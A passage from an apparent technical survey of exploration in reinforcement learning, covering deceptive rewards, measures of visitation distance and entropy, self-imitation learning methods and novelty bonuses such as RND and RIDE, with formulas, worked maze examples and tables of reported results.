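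Other measures do not reflect this distance. MMD with a narrow kernel is almost the same for 3 squares as for 30. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities state by state, becomes infinite if the new policy enters any state that the old one never visited, whether that state is adjacent or across the maze. In *Exploration by Running Away from the Past*, Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues (2024) train agents to move away from their own past distribution of visits. They consider both the Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein measures and warn that Kullback–Leibler can cause undesirable exploration in some tasks.

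Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How does Your RL Agent Explore?*, treat the whole of training as a path through visitation distributions $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_N$, which cover both states and actions. Their first index, the effort of sequential learning (ESL), divides the length of this path by the direct distance between its ends:

$$\text{ESL} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} W(d_k, d_{k+1})}{W(d_0, d_N)}.$$

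A value of 1 on the first index means the agent took the shortest path. The second index, the optimal movement ratio (OMR), is the share of the path's length that brought the agent closer to the best policy.

The team ran several algorithms 40 times each on a 5×5 grid. Q-learning with purely random exploration had an ESL of 6.3, while a greedy version, which always took the action it currently valued most, had 15.5. The random explorer's learned policy often stayed the same for long periods, yet it succeeded in every run. The greedy version's policy changed more, but it succeeded in only 84 per cent of runs. An agent whose policy has stopped changing may therefore still be gathering useful data, at least if it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. PPO and A2C cannot do this, so a long period without policy change is more worrying for them.

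Both indices assume that training ended at the best policy, which is exactly what is in doubt when a reward is deceptive. If an agent went straight to the apple and stayed there, and a researcher took its final policy as the best one, it would receive a perfect score of 1 on both. Nkhumise and colleagues bound the resulting relative error in ESL by

$$\frac{2\,W(d_N, d^*)}{W(d_0, d_N)},$$

where $d^*$ belongs to the true best policy. The bound is useful if the final policy is close to the best one. If the treasure policy is as far from the apple policy as the apple policy is from the start, the bound is 200 per cent.

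The indices also give little advance sign that an algorithm will succeed. In Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, two successful algorithms had an OMR of about 0.5 until shortly before they converged, meaning that only about half of their movement had led towards the final policy.

Records of the agent's actions can supplement these distances. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tracks how much the chosen actions change over all states to examine how an agent becomes trapped in poor policies. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) tracks the spread of PPO's actions as the agent approaches a wall in front of its goal. The spread shrinks before the agent has tried the actions that lead around the wall, which makes the agent even less likely to try them. Small updates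 together with nearly fixed actions are stronger evidence of a trap than small updates alone.

### Never found, or found and lost

An agent may end at the near goal because it never found the far one, or because it found the far goal and then stopped going there. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these failures by asking what return a perfect planner could obtain from the states the agent has already explored. Call this $R_{\text{known}}$. If $R^*$ is the best possible return and $R$ the agent's own, then

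$$R^* - R = (R^* - R_{\text{known}}) + (R_{\text{known}} - R).$$

The first bracket is the loss from poor exploration, and the second is the loss from poor use of what the agent found. In the apple-and-treasure maze, an agent that collects the apple loses 8 points. If it has never seen the treasure, $R_{\text{known}}$ is 2 and the whole loss comes from poor exploration, but if it has reached the treasure even once, $R_{\text{known}}$ is 10 and the whole loss comes from poor use of what it found. The calculation requires a planner that makes perfect use of the explored states, which is easy to build for a small maze but not for most tasks.

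Visit counts divided by stage of training often give the same answer without a planner.

| Visits during training | Final policy | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dense near the near goal, none at the far goal | Near goal | Never found the far goal and trapped |
| Spread widely, none at the far goal | Neither goal | Never found the far goal and lost |
| Some at the far goal early on, none later | Near goal | Found the far goal and lost it |
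| A growing share at the far goal | Still mostly near goal | Slow but improving |

Wang and colleagues report that in the swimming-robot maze, SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that rewards random actions as well as task success, occasionally reached the larger reward but did not learn to collect it. They suggest that it forgot its good experience. Similarly, in Invest, the game with three bankers, untrained agents used the most profitable banker but trained ones avoided it.

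More exploration would help an agent that has never found the far goal. An agent that has found the goal but stopped reaching it needs a way to retain and repeat its rare successes. A simple sign of this second problem is a best episode that scores far above the average.

### When states are not squares

All these measures depend on what counts as one state. Suppose the 100-cell room is a 10×10 square and the ten favourite cells fill one row. If a researcher groups the cells by row, one group has 90 per cent of the visits, and the entropy matches that of only 1.7 evenly used groups out of ten. If the researcher groups them by column, every group has exactly 10 per cent, so the agent appears to explore evenly.

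A map of positions can also omit important parts of the state. In a maze with a key and a locked door, an agent at the door with the key is in a different state from an agent there without it, but the map counts both as visits to the same square.

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so they almost never return to exactly the same state. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) notes that this makes counting visits directly impractical, and that researchers usually estimate novelty from prediction errors or from entropy. A common entropy estimate is, apart from constants, the average of $\ln\|x_i - x_i^{(k)}\|$, where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the visited state $x_i$. The estimate is large when the visited states lie far apart.

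*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) applies this estimate with $k=4$ to 50,500 states per seed. The states are collected by running the current policy in fresh copies of the task, to avoid mixing old behaviour with new. The paper also rescales the observations of all methods in the same way, because a change of units would otherwise change the result. Its method concerns the randomness of actions, and it did not consistently improve on SAC in the entropy of visited states. Random actions can cancel one another out, leaving the agent close to where it started.

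Images make the problem harder because each has thousands of pixels, and two images of the same place can differ in most of them. *Multimodal Reward Shaping for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that entropy estimates can vary too much to be useful when observations have so many dimensions. Researchers can compress the images first, but then whether two states count as different depends on what the compression keeps.

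For text, Dupty and colleagues count two observations as the same state only if their wording is identical. They train language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, where agents often repeat an impossible action or go back and forth between the fridge and the microwave until their steps run out. Their method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an observation has already appeared in the episode. The penalty reduced invalid and repeated actions and raised success rates.

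Exact matching works there because the simulator draws its replies from fixed templates. On a web page that displayed the time, every observation would count as new, so a looping agent would escape the penalty. The penalty would also do little against a deceptive reward, because an agent that walks straight to the near goal and ends the episode never repeats an observation.

### Entropy as a training objective

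Researchers also train agents to maximise visitation entropy directly. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan and others, 2018) introduced this objective for tasks with no external reward. The agent then has no nearby goal to mislead it, and its experience can later help it learn a task that has a reward.

Entropy is not an ordinary reward, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there. The derivative of the entropy shows how to convert it into one:

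$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial d(s)} = -\ln d(s) - 1.$$

An algorithm can estimate the current distribution of visits, reward the agent by this amount for each visit, update the policy and repeat. In the 100-cell room, the agent would initially receive about 4.4 more for a step in a rarely visited cell than for a step in an often visited one. The difference disappears as the visits even out.

In *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022) describe how the approach of Hazan and others combines the policies from successive rounds into a mixture. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random and follows it. The mixture can cover a maze evenly even though each policy goes to only one room, so its entropy can greatly exceed that of any single policy.

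The objective in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) instead depends on the visits within a single episode. In its grid example, the best agent visits every state once within the first 15 steps. An agent that chose one room at random and stayed there would score poorly.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, add constraints to entropy maximization, such as a safety limit or a requirement to stay close to a reference policy. Their method, PGP, subtracts a penalty from the entropy objective that grows with the square of any violation. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the task and the policy network, the final policy comes close to the highest entropy the constraint allows and nearly satisfies the constraint. Earlier guarantees covered only an average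 over training, so policies that stayed well within the constraint could offset others that violated it. In the final 1,000 rounds on a grid, 92 per cent of PGP's policies kept within 0.01 of the safety limit, compared with 51 per cent for the earlier method.

The proof requires a number of episodes that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many episodes. In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues made agents stay close to a reference policy that steered a moving point towards the centre of its area. The agents also concentrated there, but their visits became more even as the constraint was loosened. If the reference policy led to a near goal, a tight constraint would keep the agent trapped there.

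*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) presents EVE, a method that reduces the work of estimating visits. EVE calculates a high-entropy policy from eigenvectors instead of running each intermediate policy to count which states it visits. It performed competitively, but was tested only in deterministic grid worlds.

A related approach rewards policies for differing from one another, but the agents must first discover different behaviours. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, measure this difference as the distance between the average features of the states that each policy visits. In their robot tasks, policies trained for diversity often collapsed to a few behaviours because they too rarely discovered the alternatives. Starting with a search over whole trajectories produced more varied solutions. Averages can also hide differences, because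 an agent that goes left half the time and right half the time has the same average position as one that stays in the middle.

### What an exploration index should count

Visiting every state equally often is not always best. Mutný and colleagues consider a drone that surveys where a species lives. If several areas have the same habitat, data from one also provide information about the others, so the ideal distribution of visits leaves some areas almost unvisited.

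*Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes an index that takes rewards into account. In its example, three actions have average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that seeks information for its own sake tries the third action far too often, although a few attempts are enough to rule it out. The index falls to zero if and only if the agent eventually learns to act optimally across the whole class of tasks under consideration, so an agent trapped at a nearby goal could not bring it to zero by visiting any number of empty rooms.

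Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare policies by the evidence they collect. One policy explores at least as well as another if its records are enough to simulate the records the other would have produced, whichever possible world the agent is in.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never, and a display that shows random digits and colours. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so turns the display off permanently. An agent that inspects can still imitate the display by drawing random numbers, because the rule behind it is known. If the agent skips the inspection, no finite period of silence can tell it whether the alarm will ever ring. Yet watching the display earns a larger standard count-based bonus, and over any horizon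 of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

Visitation entropy fails similarly in a separate three-state example. One action would reveal an unknown fact about the task, but every policy that maximises entropy moves to a random state and stays there for the rest of the episode, so the visits are spread out only when averaged over many episodes.

Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always rises when exploration improves by their criterion. Using it requires specifying every world the agent might be in. They also prove limits on how far such scores can be computed.

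## Self-imitation: learning from the agent's own best episodes

Some agents reach the far goal a few times during training and still end up at the near one, partly because PPO and A2C soon discard the episodes that got there. Self-imitation keeps the agent's best episodes in memory and trains the agent to repeat them. This helps if those episodes lead towards the far goal, but if they all end at the near goal, it can make the trap harder to leave.

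### How Self-Imitation Learning works

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, proposed the method, known as SIL, to test whether repeating past successes can lead an agent to explore further. When an episode ends, the algorithm works out the discounted return $R$ that followed each step and stores the state, the action and $R$ in a buffer. It then trains on samples from the buffer with a policy loss and a value loss:

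$$\mathcal L_{\text{policy}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big(R - V_\theta(s)\big)_+, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac12\,\big(R - V_\theta(s)\big)_+^2.$$

The notation $(z)_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Reducing the policy loss makes a stored action more likely, in proportion to how far its return exceeded the critic's current estimate. Reducing the value loss raises the estimate towards that return. If the return was no higher than the estimate, both losses are zero and the step has no effect.

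An agent in the nine-cell corridor has settled on the near goal, which gives 1, while the far goal gives 6. Its value estimate at the start of an episode is about 1. Stored near-goal episodes returned 1 and stored wrong turns returned 0, so neither changes its first move. A stored far-goal episode returned 6, about 5 more than the estimate. Suppose the agent enters the corridor with probability 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01. If the value estimate stays fixed, about 110 repetitions of that episode raise the probability to 0.5. A2C uses each success only once, so it would need about as many separate successes, and at first only about one episode in 51,000 would succeed.

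SIL runs alongside the ordinary algorithm. In the Atari experiments, each A2C update used 80 new steps from 16 copies of the game and was followed by four SIL updates on 512 stored steps each. SIL samples a stored step more often the further its return exceeds the estimate. Suppose the corridor agent's buffer held 10,000 near-goal steps that each exceeded the estimate by 0.01, plus the ten steps of one far-goal episode. Strictly proportional sampling would draw those ten about a third of the time. The Atari experiments softened the priorities with an exponent of 0.6, which would reduce the share to about 4 per cent, still some 40 times the ten steps' share of the buffer.

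Oh and colleagues justify ignoring low returns with a bound. In a deterministic task, the best policy can earn at least as much from a state as the agent already has, so an estimate below a past return must be too low. This argument fails when rewards are random. Suppose one action gives 10 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 2. If the critic expects 2, the gamble has a true advantage of −1. SIL learns only from the wins, which exceed the estimate by 8, so it pushes the agent towards the gamble by 0.8 on average.

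### Keys, doors and Atari games

Oh and colleagues first tried SIL in a small grid where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. Plain A2C spent a long time on a policy that only opened the door. A count-based novelty bonus sped up learning, and SIL sped it up more. With SIL, an agent that had opened the door by chance quickly learned to do so again, which gave it many more opportunities to find the treasure.

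The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* opens with a similar task. Picking up a key earns a small reward, and the next reward comes from opening a door with it. In the best episode of each 100,000 steps, A2C often picked up the key, but it never learned to do so consistently. With SIL, the agent learned this soon after its first success and went on to open the door.

In 2018, A2C with SIL scored higher than three methods with count-based bonuses on six of seven Atari games known for difficult exploration.

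| Game | A2C with SIL | Best of three count-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 273 |
| Private Eye | 8,684 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 2,722 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 6,439 | 5,214 |
| Hero | 33,069 | 28,000 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,400 |

In Venture, the agent never received a positive reward during training, so its buffer held nothing worth imitating.

Across 49 Atari games, SIL raised A2C's median score from 96 to 139 per cent of the human level and improved its score in 35 of them. Some results differed greatly between the two sets of experiments. In the 49-game test, the agent scored only 1,100 in Montezuma's Revenge and 661 in Private Eye. Oh and colleagues used a different correction for uneven sampling in that test, which may explain part of the difference.

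They also tested a more conventional way to reuse old experience, which multiplies each update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. Its median score was only 47 per cent. SIL doesn't use this weight, which reduces the influence of a stored success as the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. For example, if an agent once entered the corridor with probability 0.5 and now does so with probability 0.01, the weight is 0.02.

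PPO with SIL learned better than plain PPO on three of six simulated robot tasks. Its advantage grew when the agent received its accumulated reward only once every 20 steps.

### Imitation as matching visits

When the whole reward comes at the end of an episode, every step has the same return apart from discounting, so the returns SIL learns from do not indicate which actions mattered. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (Gangwani, Liu and Peng, 2018) addressed this problem by training the agent to visit the same states and take the same actions as in its best trajectories.

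Their memory $\mathcal M$ holds the ten trajectories with the highest total reward so far. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the current policy's visitation distribution over states and actions, and $d_{\mathcal M}(s,a)$ that of the memory. The aim is to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, a measure of difference that stays finite even when the distributions do not overlap. An approximate gradient of this divergence has the same form as the policy gradient, with the reward replaced by

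$$r_{\text{im}}(s,a) = -\log\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)+d_{\mathcal M}(s,a)}.$$

A step nine times as common in the memory as in the agent's current behaviour earns 2.30. One equally common in both earns 0.69, and one nine times as common in the current behaviour earns 0.11. Neural networks estimate the ratio by learning to tell recent steps from stored ones. The algorithm then combines the two learning signals, usually with a weight of 0.8 on imitation and 0.2 on the task's reward.

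Gangwani and colleagues trained simulated robots under several reward schemes. In the delayed scheme, the robot received its whole reward at the last step of each episode. In the masked scheme, each reward had a 90 per cent chance of being set to zero. The dense scheme left the rewards unchanged. All runs lasted five million steps.

| Reward | Robot | PPO | PPO with SIL | Matching visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
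| Delayed | Walker | 252 | 257 | 2,996 |
| Delayed | Humanoid | 532 | 530 | 3,602 |
| Delayed | Hopper | 354 | 563 | 2,618 |
| Masked | Walker | 2,047 | 565 | 2,276 |
| Masked | Humanoid | 1,159 | 1,126 | 4,136 |
| Masked | Hopper | 2,264 | 1,387 | 2,381 |
| Dense | Walker | 3,401 | 3,973 | 3,263 |
| Dense | Humanoid | 4,149 | 3,610 | 3,339 |
| Dense | Hopper | 2,252 | 1,983 | 2,700 |

Matching visits helped most with delayed rewards, where SIL hardly improved on PPO. With dense rewards, it scored below PPO on two of these three robots. The comparison with SIL is approximate, because Gangwani and colleagues used the best SIL settings for each task but a single configuration for their own method.

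With delayed rewards, the agent learned about as well from the imitation reward alone, scoring 3,891 with the humanoid and 2,633 with the hopper. In that case, the task reward only determined which trajectories entered the memory. When the two rewards were weighted equally, the scores fell to 810 and 645.

The best memory size is less clear. Gangwani and colleagues found no consistent trend between 1 and 50 trajectories. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), which uses a similar method, reports poor results on a walking robot with memories of both 500 and 5,000 steps. A larger memory provides more examples, but their average quality is lower. In a deceptive task, it would also dilute a rare success, since one far-goal trajectory makes up a tenth of a memory of ten trajectories but only a fiftieth of a memory of fifty.

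### How imitation deepens a trap

Gangwani and colleagues describe how their method can fail in a maze with a large reward in a distant corner and a much smaller one in the opposite direction. An agent that explores little may fill its memory with paths to the smaller reward. The imitation reward then drives it further towards that goal.

SIL does harm early in training. In the nine-cell corridor, an untrained agent estimates a return of about 0.5 from the starting position. Each stored near-goal episode exceeds that estimate by 0.5, so imitating it makes the agent more likely to move left. Stored episodes that entered the corridor and failed have no effect. The imitation updates therefore add to A2C's push towards the near goal. They shrink as the estimate approaches 1, but by then the agent seldom enters the corridor and is less likely to have the one success it needs. Because SIL only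 makes past actions more likely, it also resembles the low baseline in the two-action bandit, which led agents to commit too early.

Matching visits influences the agent for longer. When the agent's behaviour and its memory both consist of the path to the near goal, each step on that path earns about 0.69, while a step into a part of the maze missing from memory earns close to 0. The imitation reward therefore discourages detours that might lead to the far goal, even after the agent has fully learned the near one.

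*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) shows this in a grid with apples nearby and gold further away. PPO with SIL soon learned to collect the apples, but its buffer filled with trajectories from that area, and it did not learn the route to the gold. A method whose memory favours diverse trajectories came close to the best possible score of about 8.5.

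The near goal can be a behavior instead of an object. Gangwani and colleagues changed a hopping robot's task so that it rewarded forward movement only beyond a certain distance, but gave a small bonus at every time step for not falling over. The self-imitating agents' memory filled with episodes in which the robot only stood upright or leaned.

Ranking episodes by reward can also mislead an agent when tasks vary in difficulty. *Towards Improving Exploration in Self-Imitation Learning using Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) studies randomly generated levels in which faster solutions earn more reward. An inefficient solution to an easy level can outscore a perfect solution to a harder one, so the buffer may fill with poor examples.

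Oh and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in Atari games. SIL often learned faster at first but sometimes got stuck, and it lowered A2C's score in Star Gunner from 57,372 to 31,309. Making fewer imitation updates, or giving them less weight later in training, solved this, but the designer has to know when imitation has stopped being useful. POSE, the team method from the apple-and-treasure maze, instead uses stored paths only as loose guidance, because Wang and colleagues expected early successes to be imperfect.

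### Agents that repel one another

Gangwani and colleagues' remedy is to train several self-imitating agents at once and push them towards different behaviour. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$ and $J$ the combined objective of reward and imitation. With $n$ agents, each update moves agent $i$ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}J(\theta_j) + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big], \qquad k(\theta_j,\theta_i) = e^{-D_{\text{JS}}(d_{\pi_j},\,d_{\pi_i})/T}.$$

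The similarity $k$ is 1 for two agents that visit the same states and take the same actions, and it falls as their behaviour diverges, at a rate controlled by the temperature $T$. The term with $\nabla J$ lets an agent learn from teammates that behave like it, while the term with $\alpha$ pushes similar agents apart. The algorithm gradually reduces $\alpha$, so the agents explore early and later concentrate on what they have found.

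The researchers tested this in a maze with a nearby region worth 1 point per step and another behind a wall worth 10 points per step. Eight self-imitating agents trained independently all got trapped around the nearby region. When the eight agents repelled one another, they covered more of the maze and several reached the better region. Independent PPO agents without imitation behaved much like the independent self-imitating ones, which suggests that imitation neither caused the trap in this maze nor removed it.

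Repulsion also helped in three robot tasks that rewarded forward movement only beyond a certain distance. The repelling team outscored EX², a method with a novelty bonus, by 769 to −286 with a running robot, 1,949 to 1,477 with the hopper and 208 to −3.9 with a four-legged ant. The team's scores come from the best of its eight agents in each of three runs, which may favour it over a method that trains one agent.

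A version that made the agents differ in their network parameters, rather than in the places they visit, performed worse. Networks with very different parameters can behave in almost the same way, so making the parameters differ does not guarantee that the agents explore different places.

The repair requires each agent to have separate value networks for the task's reward, for imitation and for its difference from each teammate, which makes 72 networks for a team of eight. If one agent finds the far goal but behaves very differently from its teammates, $k$ is small and they learn little from its gradient. The designer can keep only the best agent, but at least one agent must reach the far goal first.

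### Match or Replay

In *Match or Replay*, Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026) aim for a simpler form of self-imitation that works within PPO. It has two versions, MATCH for dense rewards and REPLAY for sparse ones.

MATCH stores the states of the single best trajectory so far. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the current trajectory's states and the stored ones, and scores each current state by its share of that distance. PPO then trains more often on the steps closest to the stored trajectory. These steps still come from the current policy, and an action with a negative advantage still becomes less likely, so MATCH does not copy the old actions.

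MATCH measures how far apart two states are by their cosine distance, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. This would work poorly for maze coordinates measured from a corner, since the squares (1, 1) and (50, 50) would count as identical. Chaudhary and colleagues used MATCH only for simulated robots, whose states contain many joint positions and speeds.

REPLAY keeps up to ten successful trajectories and sometimes gives PPO one of them instead of a new one, as if the current policy had just produced it. In most of the maze experiments, the probability of doing this was 0.3. At that rate, if nine stored trajectories ended at the near goal and one at the far goal, the far one would make up 3 per cent of the training data. The paper's pseudocode swaps the probabilities of replaying a trajectory and collecting a new one.

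The paper reports most results as learning curves. MATCH learned better than PPO and PPO with SIL on ten robot tasks, with seven runs each, although Gangwani and colleagues' method was competitive on two of them. REPLAY outperformed all of these methods in five point-maze tasks, and clearly outperformed PPO in five 3D tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as finding a goal behind a wall or inside a tunnel. Too much imitation lowered performance, and coefficients between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best on the robot tasks.

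Chaudhary and colleagues also added REPLAY to random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus based on how badly one network predicts the output of a fixed one. The score rose from 3,906 to 4,363 in Gravitar and from 3,282 to 3,589 in Solaris, but fell slightly in Venture, from 1,859 to 1,813. They took the scores for RND alone from its original paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences are hard to interpret.

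None of the maze experiments contained a deceptive reward. The paper calls the point mazes "multi-goal" because the goal moves between episodes, but each episode has only one goal. The results show that REPLAY helps an agent retain a rare success, but the experiments did not test what happens when an easier success fills the memory first.

Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition as Reinforcement*, have the agent repeat its actions in the task itself for a fixed number of further episodes whenever it sets a new record. The starting position varies slightly, so each repetition provides new data about nearby states. The method generally learned faster than standard algorithms and their SIL versions on eight simulated robot tasks.

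In a deceptive maze, the agent would repeat its first visit to the near goal because that visit set a new reward record. Later visits with the same reward would not trigger more repetitions, which would limit the wasted effort. With a fixed start and deterministic moves, however, every repetition would be identical and would reveal nothing new.

### The gap between best and average episodes

Self-imitation can improve an agent only if its best episodes are better than its usual ones. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this difference for PPO and for DQN (deep Q-network), which learns action values from a buffer of past steps. The measure is

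$$\text{gap} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_\pi}{V_{\text{best}} - V_0},$$

where $V_\pi$ is the current policy's average return, $V_0$ is the untrained policy's, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the average over the best 5 per cent of episodes. A gap of 0 means the agent usually does as well as in its best episodes, while a gap of 1 means it does no better than before training.

On a representative set of five Atari games, the gap was about 0.68 for both algorithms, so they achieved just over 30 per cent of the improvement seen in their best episodes. The result was similar when Berseth counted only recent episodes. PPO had almost no gap on HalfCheetah, an easy running task, but a large one on Montezuma's Revenge, where its average score stayed near zero despite many better episodes. Longer training did not close the gap on the difficult games.

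A large gap can come from luck, which the agent cannot learn to imitate. If luck alone spreads an agent's returns in a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the best 5 per cent still average about 162. Berseth therefore also used deterministic games, in which repeating the best sequence of actions reproduces its score, and the learned policies still fell short. In a simplified version of Breakout, though, much of DQN's gap came from the random moves it made to explore. Without them, the policy came close to its best 5 per cent.

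The measure can also miss a rare success. Suppose an agent in the apple-and-treasure maze finds the treasure once in 1,000 episodes and the apple in all the others. The best 5 per cent then average 2.16 points, barely more than the apple's 2, although the best episode earned 10. In a deterministic maze, the best episode's score is more useful. If that score is also 2, the agent has never found the treasure, and self-imitation would only make it better at collecting apples.

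Adding RND raised the agents' returns in Berseth's experiments, but it also widened the gap because the best episodes improved faster than the policy. PPO with a novelty bonus had a similar gap in the apple-and-gold grid, averaging 4 points while its best episodes earned about 8.5. Oh and colleagues had already combined self-imitation with an exploration bonus in a version of their key-and-door grid with two apples near the start. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only A2C with both SIL and a count-based bonus consistently learned to collect everything, because the bonus led it to the treasure more often and SIL helped it repeat the successful route.

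## Combination locks: bonuses for unfamiliar states

Self-imitation needs at least one success to repeat, and in some tasks random moves almost never produce one. In a combination lock, the agent must choose the right action many times in a row, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. A novelty bonus can help because it rewards every correct move that leads to an unfamiliar state, long before the lock opens.

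In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) built a difficult version with two locks. Each lock is a corridor of length $H$, and the agent's first action selects one. At each level, only one of ten actions leads onward, and the other nine lead to a dead state where the agent earns nothing and cannot recover. Every correct move gives a reward of $-1/H$. One corridor ends with a reward of 5 and the other with a reward of 2, but the agent cannot tell at the start which is which.

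This task contains two traps. Penalties over a complete run total about 1, so opening the better lock yields a net reward of about 4 and opening the worse one about 1, while a fatal first move yields 0. With ten levels, random actions open a lock once in ten billion attempts, so in the agent's experience correct moves only lose points, and it learns to fail immediately. An agent that escapes this trap may fall into the second by opening the worse lock and then returning to it instead of looking for the better one.

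PPO found the best solution in all 20 runs with two levels, but in none with 5, 10 or 15 levels. With two levels, one random attempt in 100 succeeds, which is frequent enough for PPO to recover. The agent in the four-cell corridor recovered for the same reason.

### From visit counts to random networks

The simplest is the count-based bonus, $\lambda/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. With $\lambda = 1$, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. This works only if states repeat, but in a video game almost every screen differs from all earlier ones.

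Pseudo-counts extend the idea to images. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, summarise the calculation. A density model assigns the image a probability $\rho$, which would rise to $\rho'$ if the model trained on the image once more. If the model behaved like a simple tally of $\hat N$ sightings among $\hat n$ images, these would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving for the count gives

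$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one more round of training raises the probability from 0.0200 to 0.0297, for example, the pseudo-count is 2.

Another approach bases the bonus on prediction error. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a network predicts features of the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the squared error. The error shrinks as the agent gains experience of a place, but it stays high wherever the outcome is random.

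Random network distillation (RND) avoids predicting the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a network $f$ random parameters that never change, and train a second network $\hat f_\theta$ to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is

$$b(s) = \|\hat f_\theta(s) - f(s)\|^2.$$

The target $f(s)$ never changes for a given input, so a large error usually means that the second network has trained on few similar states. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. The more examples of a digit the network had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

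RIDE rewards actions that change something. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, define the bonus as

$$b(s_t,a_t) = \frac{\|\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\|}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned summary of the state, and $N_{\text{ep}}$ counts visits within the current episode. One network learns to predict the next summary, and another learns to infer the action from two consecutive summaries, so training does little to make the summary include things that the agent cannot influence. Dividing by the square root of the episodic count discourages the agent from repeatedly opening and closing the same door to collect the bonus, since the fourth arrival in a state earns half as much as the first.

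NovelD rewards crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, introduced its formula under that earlier name:

$$b(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \max\left(\frac{1}{N(s_{t+1})}-\frac{1}{N(s_t)},\,0\right),$$

paid only on the first visit to $s_{t+1}$ in an episode. A step from a state with 100 visits to a state with one earns 0.99. A step between two states with 100 visits each earns nothing. In practice, RND errors stand in for the inverse counts.

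### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose a near goal beside the start is worth 1 and ends the episode, while a corridor of ten cells leads the other way. If the agent has visited each corridor cell $N$ times, another trip down the corridor earns a total bonus of about $10\lambda/\sqrt N$. Ignoring discounting and any bonus near the goal, the trip is worth more than the near goal as long as $N < (10\lambda)^2$.

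| $\lambda$ | Bonus at $N=1$ | Bonus at $N=100$ | Bonus at $N=10{,}000$ | Visits until the bonus falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | never above 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the agent has about 100 trips to find a larger reward at the far end. If it finds one and learns the route, it keeps going there for that reward after the bonus fades. Otherwise the near goal becomes the better choice again, and the agent returns to it.

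A larger $\lambda$ gives the agent more time to explore but distorts the objective for longer. Suppose the agent already knows the way to a reward of 6, and there is an unexplored side room of 40 cells. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonuses from touring the room exceed that reward for the first 44 tours, and with $\lambda = 10$, they exceed it for more than 4,000.

In a combination lock, the bonus can make the number of tries grow linearly with length instead of exponentially. An agent that always returned to the deepest level it had reached would need ten tries on average to find the next correct action, so a ten-level lock would take about 100 tries instead of ten billion. However, the bonus must stay large enough to keep the agent trying for that long. By the final level, the agent has passed the most recent cell about ten times and the first one about 90 times. An attempt then earns about $1.6\lambda$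 in bonuses and loses about 0.9 in reward, so $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 0.6.

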